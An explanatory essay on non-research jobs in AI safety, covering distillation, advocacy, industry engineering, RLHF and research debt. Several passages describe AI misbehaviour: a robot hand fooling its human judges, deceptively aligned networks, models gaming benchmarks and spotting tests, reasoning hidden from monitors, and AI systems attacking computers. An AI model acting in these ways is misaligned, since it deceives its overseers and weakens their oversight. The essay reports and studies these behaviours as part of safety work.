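# Non-research roles in AI safety: communicators, distillers and machine-learning engineers in industry

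## How work on AI safety is divided among researchers, explainers, advocates and engineers

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Governments or criminals could misuse a powerful system, or the system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers never intended. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the worst cases come largely from misalignment, because a capable enough system might make and carry out plans that take influence over the world away from people. People dispute how likely this is, and 80,000 Hours has itself written at length about why its view might be wrong. Common Dreams, a news site, reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

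Direct alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Most of it is empirical. Researchers run experiments on existing models, for instance to see whether a model will deceive its users, or study the inside of the network to explain what it does (interpretability). A smaller group works on theory, trying to define mathematically what properties a safe future system should have and how to check for them. Related technical work has more modest goals, such as limiting the harm a system can do even if its aims are bad. Headcounts of the field usually combine all of these groups.

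### What each kind of worker does in a week

*What is it like doing AI safety work?* collects interviews with ten researchers. They were not a random sample, and the interviews date from about 2022, so the tools have since changed. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings three days a week, and his team tried to keep the other two free. He spent his time choosing the next experiment, building interfaces for contractors to supply data, and adjusting algorithms. On days of empirical work, Alex Turner spent about six hours coding, one reading and one or two in conversation. John Wentworth, a theorist, stood at a whiteboard while a colleague interrupted him with questions, which he estimated made him two to five times as productive. A project by Ethan Perez took about a month of reading and brainstorming, then one to six months of getting something to work or giving up on it, then another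 month of final experiments and writing. The result is usually a paper or a long post, sometimes with code.

Distillation means rewriting existing research so that others can understand and use it. (Engineers also use the word for an unrelated technique, training one AI model on another's outputs.) A distiller takes a result buried in a long paper or a series of forum posts and works through it until they can follow the argument without the original. They ask the researchers about any step that doesn't seem to follow, write a draft for someone with less background, and usually redraft it several times after that reader gets lost. The product might be a tutorial, a survey or a set of lecture notes.

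Researchers do some of this explaining themselves. Wentworth needed about a day to write a post if the ideas were already worked out, and Turner set aside a few days to several weeks to communicate a large batch of results. Wentworth also said that one of the least enjoyable parts of the job was explaining an idea across a large "inferential gap", to a reader who lacks many of the steps in between. Distillers do that work for other people's research.

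A communicator explains AI risk to people outside the research field, in books, videos, journalism or talks. Their schedule depends on the medium. A newspaper reporter may file several stories in the time a video team takes to settle a script. Videos can also require many people. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, the companion page to a video that drew heavily on books and articles about OpenAI, lists more than thirty references and credits twelve people, including a writer-director, production designers and animators.

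An advocate is a communicator who seeks a particular decision from a lawmaker, official or company. One expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* wanted advocates to be "laser focused on what specific action they want specific people to take". The jobs it describes include press work, drafting bill text, running a call-in campaign and maintaining relationships with legislators' staff.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes her work for ControlAI, a campaign group. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, perhaps three a week. She wrote to them cold and kept following up when they didn't answer. Meetings lasted about 45 minutes, and a colleague usually joined her. Most of the politicians knew AI only from occasional use of a chatbot. She kept roughly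 80% of her pitch the same between meetings and experimented with the rest. Each meeting built up to asking the politician to publicly support ControlAI's campaign, and she tried to remember to ask which colleague she should see next.

Advocacy in the United States involves more events. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, described how his staff lobbied Congress. They met most of the congressional aides responsible for AI about once a quarter, for half an hour each. They hosted panels on subjects the aides already cared about, such as AI and music, partly to meet aides who had never heard of the group. They also drafted a model bill and wrote op-eds to make their next meeting request look credible. In just under two years, a staff averaging around six people held 406 meetings, or about four a week.

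A practitioner is an engineer or applied scientist who builds, tests or deploys machine-learning systems and whose job is not safety research. The employer might be a bank that wants to catch fraud or a frontier AI company, one of the handful (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that develop the most capable models. Practitioners prepare data, write and review code, test changes before release, and investigate why a system behaved oddly for a customer. They produce systems that people use, and they make many small decisions about what to test and log. At a frontier company, much of this is capabilities work, meaning that its main effect is to make AI more powerful.

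An engineer on a safety team may write code very similar to what machine-learning engineers write elsewhere. 80,000 Hours points out that many junior roles in empirical safety research are engineering roles, and it suggests trying an ordinary machine-learning job to find out whether one would like the research.

People also move between these jobs, or hold two at once. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, both campaigns and does research. Dan Hendrycks, one of the ten interviewees, spent most of his time as a doctoral student managing other people's projects. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* mentions people who left technical roles for communications or policy because they thought the field needed those more. Managers and operations staff are also non-researchers, and organisations stall without them. But the argument for their work is mostly about how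 to run an organisation, and the disputes below are not about them.

### How a research field came to want other workers

AI safety grew slowly around research, and demand for other kinds of workers is recent. In 2017, two machine-learning researchers, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, coined the term "research debt" for the effort each newcomer must spend because a field explains its ideas badly. In 2022, Wentworth put out a public call for distillers. Advocacy grew from 2023, when ControlAI, Pause AI and the Center for AI Policy all started. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000 and one of the oldest groups in the field, moved from technical research to advocacy in 2024. In 2026, employees campaigned inside frontier companies, including at OpenAI over the use of its models for domestic surveillance.

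The most useful recent headcount is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September of that year. It works in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time people count as one. The estimate is about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical side had been growing by about 21% a year; if that has continued, it stands somewhere near 750 at the end of 2026. Adding up the rows of its tables gives this split:

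| Type of work | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 620 |
| Governance | 223 |
| Non-technical research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting | 20 |
| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 6 |

Advocates make up about 7% of the total. Distillers and communicators have no row of their own, so anyone who does that work is counted in another row.

These numbers are rough. The author used an AI search tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites and guessed how many staff worked on safety. Apart Research is listed twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. OpenAI is listed with 15 technical safety staff and Anthropic with 40, which look low for companies of their size. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the method counts people at organisations explicitly labelled "AI safety" and so misses many in universities. The method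 also overcounts in places. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count.

The label "advocacy" is loose too. The count puts Encode AI under governance, but 80,000 Hours lists it among the top advocacy organisations. The table gives about two researchers per advocate on the non-technical side, or about ten if technical staff are included. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives about 3.6 for the United States. All of these ratios could be right, depending on who counts as a researcher, and advocates are the smaller group in each.

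AI practitioners far outnumber safety researchers. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a June 2026 study from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. That estimate excludes people who only use AI tools in other jobs, but it still amounts to more than 800 US developers for every technical safety researcher in the worldwide count.

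### What one more person adds

Comparing the roles requires three ideas from economics and career advice, which can be illustrated with lifeguards at a swimming pool. Suppose five lifeguards make twenty rescues in a summer, and one of them, Ana, makes four. If Ana had never applied, the pool would have hired the runner-up, a slightly slower swimmer who would have made three of those four rescues. Ana's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which is one rescue. Her replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work equally well, was high. If nobody else had wanted the job and the other guards had been too busy to help, her counterfactual impact would have been all four rescues.

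The pool's five lifeguards make an average of four rescues each, but they already watch most of the water. If the pool hired a sixth, that guard might add only one rescue, which is the marginal value of another lifeguard there. The first lifeguard at an unguarded beach might add ten.

A role can be vital, with a very high average value, and still be a poor choice for the next person. The reverse can also be true. A large part of the argument is about how much one more person would add to alignment research in 2026.

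The runner-up for a job does something else instead, possibly something just as useful. A person's counterfactual impact can also be negative. 80,000 Hours warns that both technical research and advocacy can do harm, since a researcher may end up advancing AI capabilities and one badly run meeting can lose other groups their access to a lawmaker. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a person hadn't taken a job. When a bill passes, several groups may claim part of the credit, and it is hard for any of them to know whether the bill would have passed without them.

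Headcounts alone are weak evidence of how much difference one engineer makes. In a country with half a million AI developers, an engineer's technical skills look very easy to replace. But the choice of engineer could still matter a great deal if the next candidate would have built the same system and skipped the safety tests.

People concerned about AI safety give four kinds of advice about what work to do. Some put direct research first, arguing that goodwill and regulation won't help if nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe. Others would have more people explain that research to other researchers, because a result does little good while only a few can follow it. A third group wants more people to persuade the public and lawmakers, since companies may not use a safety method unless someone makes them. A fourth recommends ordinary machine-learning jobs, because engineers decide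 how real systems are built and tested. Some people strongly oppose this last view because they think taking a job at a frontier company mainly helps the company develop AI faster.

Much of the disagreement is about whether communication about AI risk changes what people believe and decide, whether employees can change what their companies do, and which kind of worker the field lacks most.

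## The case for putting direct research first

People who put direct research first think that all other safety work depends on solving the alignment problem, and that anyone with a real talent for alignment research should therefore usually do it. 80,000 Hours has long listed technical safety research among the careers it most recommends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent about a decade on such research before it turned to advocacy. Few people who hold this view would tell everyone to become a researcher, and the view gives someone who would be mediocre at research little reason to do it.

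### Why research might come first

Companies and governments can adopt only methods that exist. A legislature could require every developer to show that its models won't resist human control, but developers couldn't comply without a test that can show this. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes nearly this situation. After a run of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, several industry leaders called for slower development, and people began to discuss how outside groups might verify companies' promises. Ajeya Cotra, who has written about AI risk for years, worries that this is "putting the cart before the horse", because the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models to game those benchmarks. Cotra's remedy is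 more openness about the evidence, not more researchers, but openness won't produce a measurement that nobody has invented.

This step of the argument has a gap, because a government can ban very large training runs without knowing anything about alignment, and some advocates want such a ban. The usual answer is that a pause only gives researchers more time, and they would still have to solve alignment before it ended.

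Communicators also depend on researchers for much of their evidence. A campaigner who tells a minister that AI models sometimes deceive their users has a stronger case if someone has caught a model doing it and ruled out innocent explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the needs that now shape his team's work at Anthropic. Journalists can report some incidents without waiting for a paper, such as the 2026 cases of AI systems attacking real people's computers. But someone has to investigate why the systems did it, and the answer affects what lawmakers should do next.

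Another argument for putting direct research first is that few people can do it. Suppose a physicist could both run good alignment experiments and write good press releases. Hundreds of other people could write the press releases about as well, but very few could design the experiments, so the physicist probably does more good as a researcher. The argument is weaker when few people could do the alternative job either. For example, a lawmaker may trust a respected scientist on a technical question in a way they would never trust a press officer, and there are few respected scientists. Competition for research posts also complicates the comparison.

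Finally, one good method can spread to every developer. Only one team has to invent it, and anyone who reads the paper can use it. An advocate usually has to persuade each country separately, and an engineer mostly affects one company's products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on the same kind of spread to defend his company's strategy in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei argues that by showing that responsible development is possible, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". He adds that this works far better for a company at the frontier. Many people in AI safety dispute that, but someone can reject it and still think that developers copy methods that work.

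### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

People on all sides use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as their example. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. This works well for chess, where a programmer can write down what counts as winning. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer to a question about a tax return, but people can often recognise a helpful answer, so RLHF uses their judgments instead.

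For a chatbot, developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and has then practised on good answers written by people. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. It gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

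P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula gives 50% if the two scores are equal and about 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score as the chatbot drifts from the original model. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to produce odd text that scores very well but that no one would want to read.

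The weak point is human judgment, because people reward what looks good to them, which may differ from what is good. In an early experiment at OpenAI, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that the people watching thought it had succeeded. A system that understands its work much better than its judges do has far more room to mislead them in this way.

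### From safety project to industry standard

RLHF came largely from people who were worried about safety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Christiano, who later led a safety team at OpenAI, explained his reasons for the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) and wrote that he still stood behind them. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well until it was too late to correct. But he thought researchers could hardly study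 these failures, or how to fix them, until somebody had a basic version running.

OpenAI's researchers applied the method to a language model in 2019 and to writing summaries in 2020. In 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger but hadn't had this training. ChatGPT followed that November. Anthropic and DeepMind were already training chatbots in the same way, and Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 2023. Developers have since changed the method, often by letting an AI model do some of the judging, but training on preferences became a normal part of building a chatbot.

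RLHF went from a small group of researchers to every major developer in about six years, without any law requiring it. It is hard to think of better evidence that one good method can spread everywhere, but this is much weaker evidence that research makes AI safe. RLHF made chatbots more helpful and less abusive, but it left open the problem Christiano had foreseen, of how to judge a system whose work people can't check. He warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

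### Did it also speed AI up?

RLHF, the training that made models better behaved, also made them much easier to sell. One commenter in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. If this is right, some of the most successful safety research so far also shortened the time left to solve the remaining safety problems.

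Christiano thought RLHF mattered much less to the companies' income. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that cruder tricks can fix many of the obvious faults. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models already were, so progress would have come later and more abruptly. The $10 billion is one person's guess, and RLHF's effect is hard to separate from everything else about ChatGPT, which also had a newer underlying model than GPT-3, had a simple chat window and was free to use.

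Another defence is that RLHF would have arrived anyway. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and the participant thought he would "pretty obviously" have used RLHF or something equally good.

If someone else would soon have invented RLHF, as this defence assumes, the safety researchers did little to speed AI up, but they also did little to make it safer, much as the runner-up at the swimming pool would have made most of Ana's rescues. They could still claim to have provided a head start of a few extra years to find out how the method fails. The same participant had doubts even about that, because most of the techniques meant to build on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3. Someone who believes in research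 can accept all of this and conclude that the best projects are those that companies have no commercial reason to do themselves.

### How much remains unsolved

Two documents from late 2026 suggest that alignment is a long way from solved, so one more researcher could still add something useful.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. It broke the case into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment across most situations, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic also listed ways it might be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they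 get larger.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

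The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and they kept all their conclusions. Their main reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. A working alignment method would give a lasting reason, but the review found little sign of such a method.

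Some of the faults the reviewers found call for better engineering more than for new science. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, and a company can improve its monitoring by putting more money and care into it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, thinks Anthropic could manage the job if the world mainly needs "operational excellence" and people who care about safety. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone". The case for putting research first is much stronger if the problems do go that far.

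Interpretability researchers have also lowered their aims. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts that people can understand and describing how the parts interact. A full account has proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had already described a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could test its progress directly.

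Urgency is part of the reason for Anthropic's change. Developers catch much bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this becomes less useful as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is therefore building tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

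### Whether good results need someone to carry them

Critics of the research-first view reply that a method does nothing until somebody uses it. Only a few dozen people may understand the paper that describes it, and a company that understands the method may still decide that it costs too much.

Advocates of direct research reply that strong results attract an audience without promotion. Engineers at AI companies read research, and a method that plainly works saves them from inventing one. Nobody had to lobby Meta to use RLHF. Anthropic's monitors reached its live systems because the researchers who developed the tools work for the company.

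RLHF is an easy case, though, because it made the product better and because OpenAI's own researchers spent the five years between the backflip and ChatGPT making it work on language models. Companies have no such commercial reason to adopt a safety method that makes a model slower or more expensive.

Findings can sometimes persuade a company to accept a cost. Amodei told his critics that Anthropic put strong safeguards against biological misuse on its models, at real commercial expense, after worrying results from trials of how much the models could help with such work. Slowing down costs far more than adding a filter. One of the complaints Amodei was answering, which Mowshowitz also lists, was that Anthropic had revised its safety policy and dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for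 flexibility. As Cotra notes, Anthropic and OpenAI both later reported slowing some of their training for safety, but that was after their systems had misbehaved in public. The reply therefore holds up rather poorly for expensive methods, though it holds up well for those that pay for themselves.

The case for putting direct research first also depends on readers being able to tell when a result is strong. With RLHF, they could compare two answers side by side and see which was better. A theorist's result about what goals a future system might form can't be demonstrated that way, and an engineer might need weeks of reading to find out whether it matters.

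## The case for people who explain research to other researchers

An engineer who needs weeks of reading to find out whether a result matters will usually give up, and the result goes unused. Distillers try to shorten the reading. They argue that research fields lose an enormous amount of time to bad explanations, and that someone good at explaining can save much of that time.

### Research debt

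In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) borrowed their idea from programmers, who use the term "technical debt" for quick, messy code that somebody will have to clean up later. A researcher does much the same by publishing an idea in the first form that works. This might save the author a week, but everyone who wants to use the idea then has to work out for themselves what the author could have told them.

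The author saves the effort once, but every reader pays for it. If an author spends a hours explaining an idea and each of N readers spends b hours understanding it, the total cost is

a + bN

A better explanation takes more effort to write but less effort for each reader to understand, and with enough readers the effort saved matters far more. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours altogether.

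The problem gets worse as a field grows, because researchers have to read one another. Suppose it takes five hours to understand a colleague's main idea. In a group of 30, each person could understand everyone else's in 145 hours, or under a month of work. In a group of 600, roughly the size of technical AI safety in 2025, it would take nearly 3,000 hours. People cope by specialising, and the field splits into groups that can't follow each other's work. Better explanations let a field grow larger before this happens.

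Research debt also includes ideas that nobody has properly digested. A researcher may have a much clearer version of an idea in their head than the one in print, or the whole field may be stuck with clumsy notation. Olah and Carter thought that a good explanation often transforms the idea rather than just polishing it, and that this could take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

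Olah and Carter thought good researchers neglect explanation because they gain more from finding new results. They doubted that researchers write badly on purpose to make their work look difficult. Plenty of other people wanted to explain research, according to Olah and Carter, but they had no career path and their colleagues didn't count explaining as a real contribution.

### Wentworth's call

Five years later, Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* (2022) applied this to AI safety. He described many technical alignment researchers as "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their work, and said he hadn't found it much easier himself. One of his posts, on the mathematics of abstraction, appeared about two months after he had roughly worked out the ideas because they were so hard to explain, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good.

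Wentworth wanted two sorts of distiller. An independent distiller picks published work and explains it. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though for a wider audience than Wentworth had in mind. An "adjunct" distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking about. Mark Xu had done this for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, apparently as a step towards doing research himself. An adjunct saves the researchers' time and can speed up the research, since a good example sometimes helps researchers who are stuck.

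Distillers do much of their work before they start writing. A distiller reading a proof first has to find out what the author wanted it for, which may not be in the paper. Then they invent a small example and work through the argument with it by hand. This tends to show which one or two steps the argument mainly depends on, and the distiller builds an intuitive explanation around them. Finally, they connect that explanation to the problem the proof was supposed to help with.

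One distillation of a theorem of Wentworth's begins with a poker player who never makes a decision if another would be better in every possible world, meaning whatever cards the other players hold. Readers can easily see why a good player would avoid such decisions. The rest of the piece shows that anyone who avoids them can be described as weighing up probabilities. A reader who has the poker player in mind knows what each line of the mathematics is about.

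Wentworth thought that few people could invent examples and extract the story from a proof, and that a lack of these skills would limit how much independent distillers could do. Distillers also have to do most of the work of getting ideas from the researcher to the reader, so that neither has to struggle. An adjunct distiller must be able to write decent drafts quickly without fussing over them.

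He advised people to start by choosing some research and distilling it. The results are easy to show to a funder, although the first few may not be good. Adjunct work is harder to get because it requires a willing researcher, but he thought people should ask more often. As a trial, a would-be adjunct could interview a researcher about one piece of work and write it up. Another participant in the discussion suggested sitting beside someone from the intended audience while they read the draft and think aloud, as software designers do with their users.

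### How one idea changed as people explained it

Wentworth considers a famous alignment paper one of the most valuable distillations in the field. He says many people were already using its ideas before it came out.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, a short page that LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates to about 2016, warns that a system under heavy pressure to perform can turn into something with goals of its own. For example, natural selection produced brains because they helped genes to spread, but the brains then began to pursue other things. The page calls such a thing a "daemon" of the process that made it, and describes a hypothetical one that takes over an AI to maximise something that once correlated with the amount of available memory. Readers need to know several other jargon terms to follow the page, and it doesn't define an optimiser exactly.

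*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) begins by defining an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The training process that produces a neural network is an optimiser. If the finished network also runs a search, it is a second optimiser, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below".

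This let the authors divide one vague worry into two problems. Outer alignment means making the objective used in training match what the programmers want. Inner alignment means making the network's own objective match the one used in training. Their example was a system rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. They also dropped the word "daemon", which made people think of humans, and warned readers not to imagine a separate creature inside the network.

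The result was much more precise but long. One newcomer who set out to distil it remembered each sentence as being dense. Rafael Harth wrote *Inner Alignment* (2020) for people who had found the original too long or too technical, and subtitled it as an explanation for a twelve-year-old.

Harth starts further back, by explaining that training finds, out of a vast number of possible programs, one that performs well on examples. If all the cats in the training photographs are white, it might find a program that looks for white things with four legs. His next example is a set of mazes in which the shortest path always runs through red doors to a red exit. A program that repeatedly searches for the next red door beats one that searches for the exit, so training selects it, and it will still look for red doors in an ordinary maze. Harth introduces the paper's terms only after these examples, and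 he defines inner alignment in a single sentence.

The hardest idea in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training only so that it can pursue something else later. Harth compares such a network to a school friend who wanted things the Bible forbade but tried hard to obey it so he could get to heaven.

Harth left out much of the paper's analysis of when such networks are likely to appear, and he warned that the missing details hurt his treatment of deceptive alignment most. He also explained why a network would rarely adopt the training objective outright, but when a reader showed Hubinger this explanation, Hubinger thought it wasn't the paper's argument. Harth agreed and rewrote it, but several introductory courses on AI risk had already put the post on their reading lists.

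Several readers also asked how the maze program differed from the cat program, since both had learned the wrong thing from unrepresentative examples. Harth replied that the maze program runs a search while the cat program only applies rules. When one of them asked what separates a search from a set of rules, he admitted that he didn't know a simple way to put it. The original paper has the same difficulty. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals that worry them. Harth's two examples made this problem easy to see, even for people who would have skimmed past the footnote.

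The blogger Scott Alexander explained the same paper in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), this time for general readers, using an obscure joke about it then circulating online.

### When a distillation is worth writing

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a distiller spends 200 hours on an explanation, and 150 people read it and each save 4 hours. The readers save 600 hours in total, so the field gains 400. With 50 readers, the time saved would equal the time spent.

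The table changes one assumption at a time. Its unit is an hour of the distiller's time, so a reader's hour worth three times as much counts as three.

| Assumption changed | Value to readers | Gain after 200 hours of writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 |
| 40 readers | 160 | −40 |
| 1,000 readers | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| A reader's hour is worth half the distiller's | 300 | 100 |
| A reader's hour is worth three times the distiller's | 1,800 | 1,600 |
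| A mistake costs one reader in ten 20 hours | 300 | 100 |
| A mistake costs one reader in five 20 hours | 0 | −200 |

The number of readers makes the biggest difference here, and it is hard to predict. Olah's 100,000 readers came from the whole of machine learning. Technical AI safety has perhaps 750 people spread over many specialities, so 150 careful readers would be a lot for one piece of theory. A text that courses adopt can reach many more because new students arrive every year, but they also learn any mistakes in it.

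Two hundred hours is high for a single post. One writer took about three days to distill some of Wentworth's mathematics, and spent only two or three hours of that understanding it. If the post saves each reader four hours, about six readers would together save as much time as the writer spent. The writer also took about two hours of Wentworth's time, and was unhappy with the result because it used far too many words on a point that seemed fairly obvious in the end.

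The value of people's time also affects who should do the distilling. If the writer could otherwise have done excellent research, the field loses more research for each hour spent writing, and the explanation has to reach many more readers to be worthwhile. A student who is learning the subject anyway gives up much less.

These sums leave out an important benefit. They count every reader as someone who would otherwise have struggled through the original, but many of Harth's readers would probably never have opened it. He gave those people an idea they wouldn't otherwise have had, rather than saving them time. That idea may be worth more than four hours or nothing, depending on what they did with it.

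### What happened when people tried

One attempt to create more distillers had run into trouble before Wentworth's call. Olah and Carter helped launch *Distill*, an online journal for explanations and interactive articles, alongside their 2017 essay. They hoped a journal would give this work the status of real research, so that more people would be able to do it.

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. The editors, including Olah, no longer believed in the plan, because liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones didn't take them more seriously in a journal. The editors now thought the main obstacle was the effort these articles take and the rare mix of scientific and design skills they require. Volunteers had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission, on top of the authors'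 own work. They were coaching people whose articles they might then have to reject, and several burned out.

In 2017 Olah and Carter wrote that many people wanted to do distillation and lacked only support. That part of the original case is weaker now, because by 2021 Distill's editors described the group of people with these interests as small and had written a fair share of the articles themselves.

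Wentworth's call nevertheless led to a burst of activity. In 2022 a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a distillation contest with about $9,000 in prizes. It drew 48 entries from 26 universities, and five people working on alignment judged them. First prize went to an explanation of one of Wentworth's research programmes.

The organiser judged the contest's impact mostly by the people it had found. Most of the entries from Berkeley came from people who had never been in contact with her group, and after consulting Wentworth she reported that the winner seemed about ready for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. She and others had spent roughly 140 hours on the contest. Finding a few promising recruits may be worth those hours, but it is a different benefit from saving researchers' time. She did mention that she and a couple of others had found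 the entries helpful to read.

*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a six-week course that began that September. Groups of three or four people would spend two weeks on what makes a distillation useful, three on understanding some research and writing it up, and the last on what had gone wrong. The organisers admitted that they weren't sure what makes a distillation great.

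Someone who later reviewed Wentworth's call for distillers on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers post, thought that some of the new distillations were great but many were "kinda meh", and had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. People often wrote distillations to learn the subject, which was reasonable for them but left everyone else with more weak explanations to sort through. The reviewer also pointed out that Wentworth had asked for people to take up distilling as a role, but the result was mostly individual pieces, since a contest doesn't give anyone a job.

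Wentworth broadly accepted a similar criticism that his call hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. The critic argued that explaining depends heavily on taste and that almost nobody can reliably do it well, so encouragement and prize money will mostly produce mediocre work. Wentworth agreed that nobody really knows how to produce great explanations. But he thought great explainers should be unusually easy to spot, because their work is public and readers can test whether they've understood it by trying to use it. That suggests that finding the few good explainers and paying them properly would be a better plan than running another contest.

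Distillers would also need a real salary, because academia offers them little. When someone asked academics on Reddit about a plan to rewrite a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, with full credit to its author, many called it plagiarism.

### A distillation for governments

The *International AI Safety Report*, the largest piece of distillation in AI safety, is written mainly for governments. After the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023, Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead a review of the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage those risks. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the second, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

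It does for officials what Harth did for students. For instance, researchers had found in many separate experiments that models could often tell a test from real use. The 2026 edition brings these findings together and explains that, for a regulator, they mean testing before release might miss a dangerous ability or tendency. It doesn't recommend particular policies, which separates it from advocacy.

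The break-even calculation is quite different for such a report. It must have taken many thousands of hours to write, and few ministers will read hundreds of pages. But an official's mistake can affect a whole country, so saving one official from a bad misunderstanding could be worth far more than four hours. Most of the British politicians García Martínez briefed knew little about AI, which suggests that policymakers' understanding could improve a lot. It is hard to show that the report has changed any particular decision, though, because officials also hear from companies, campaigners and their own advisers.

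Such a broad review is also slow to produce. The team added two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The second edition came out before AI systems broke into outside organisations' computers during tests in the summer of 2026, so an official who relied on it alone would have missed some of the most relevant evidence.

### Whether explaining is separate from research

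Some researchers doubt that distillation is a separate job from research. Anyone doing original research spends a lot of time being confused by something and slowly becoming less confused. A distiller does the same and then writes down what they learned. If they find a mistake along the way, they have done original research. One alignment researcher who spent five months on such a writing project thought he had probably learned more from writing it than anyone would from reading it.

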